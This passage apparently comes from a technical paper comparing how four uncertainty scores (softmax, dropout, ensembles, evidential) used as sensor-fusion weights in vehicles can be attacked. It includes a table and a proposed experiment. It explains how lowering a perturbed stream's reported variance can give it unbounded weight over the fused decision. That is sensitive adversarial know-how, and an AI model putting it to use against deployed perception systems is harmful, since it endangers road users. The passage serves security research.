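| Computation for the attack | one gradient | one gradient with dropout off, or 150 steps of 30 passes* | one gradient per member, or 150 steps of 5 passes* | many PGD steps of one pass† |
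| Knowledge used | gradients and true labels | gradients and true labels; gradients only* | gradients and true labels; gradients only* | gradients, and true labels for label attacks† |
| Direction tested | down if right, up if wrong | down if right, up if wrong; uncertainty lowered* | down if right, up if wrong; uncertainty lowered* | label attacks, and uncertainty raised or lowered† |
| Lowest variance reached | does not apply | about 10⁻⁴* | about 10⁻⁶* | does not apply |
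| Leverage as a weight | at most K-fold if proportional | no limit with inverse variance | no limit with inverse variance | no limit with total evidence or inverse vacuity |

The first row can't show that evidential networks are harder to attack, because their figure comes from smaller images, a different norm and an attack on the label. Kopetzki and colleagues also found that the evidence still carried some information at a perturbation length of 0.2. The threshold could easily be lower for an attack designed to reorder the scores.

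The knowledge row covers attackers with access to the network, a strong assumption for a vehicle on the road. Dropout has a slight advantage when the attacker lacks that access. Using substitute networks and a budget of 0.05, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked MobileNetV2 so that its softmax confidence ranked predictions worse than a random order would (an AURC × 1,000 of 318, against 282 for random). With thirty dropout passes, the figure was 275, slightly better than random.

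An attacker who only wants influence over the fused result doesn't need the true labels. If the weight has no upper limit, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the other sensors either, because pushing the variance as low as possible is enough. If weights are proportional to confidence, predicting whether the attack will succeed requires knowing how many clean streams there are and how confident each one is.

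A stream's influence on the fused result causes harm only if the stream is also wrong. The stabilizing attack is therefore dangerous mainly when the stream is already wrong, for example in fog, while the auto-target attack can cause the error itself.

A direct comparison of the four scores would need two or more separate sensors, with the same data and kind of network for each score. The attacker would perturb one sensor and follow the gradient of the final fused decision, including the part that passes through the fusion weight. Repeating the attack with the weights frozen at their clean values would show how much of the damage comes from the false prediction and how much from the influence the score gave it.
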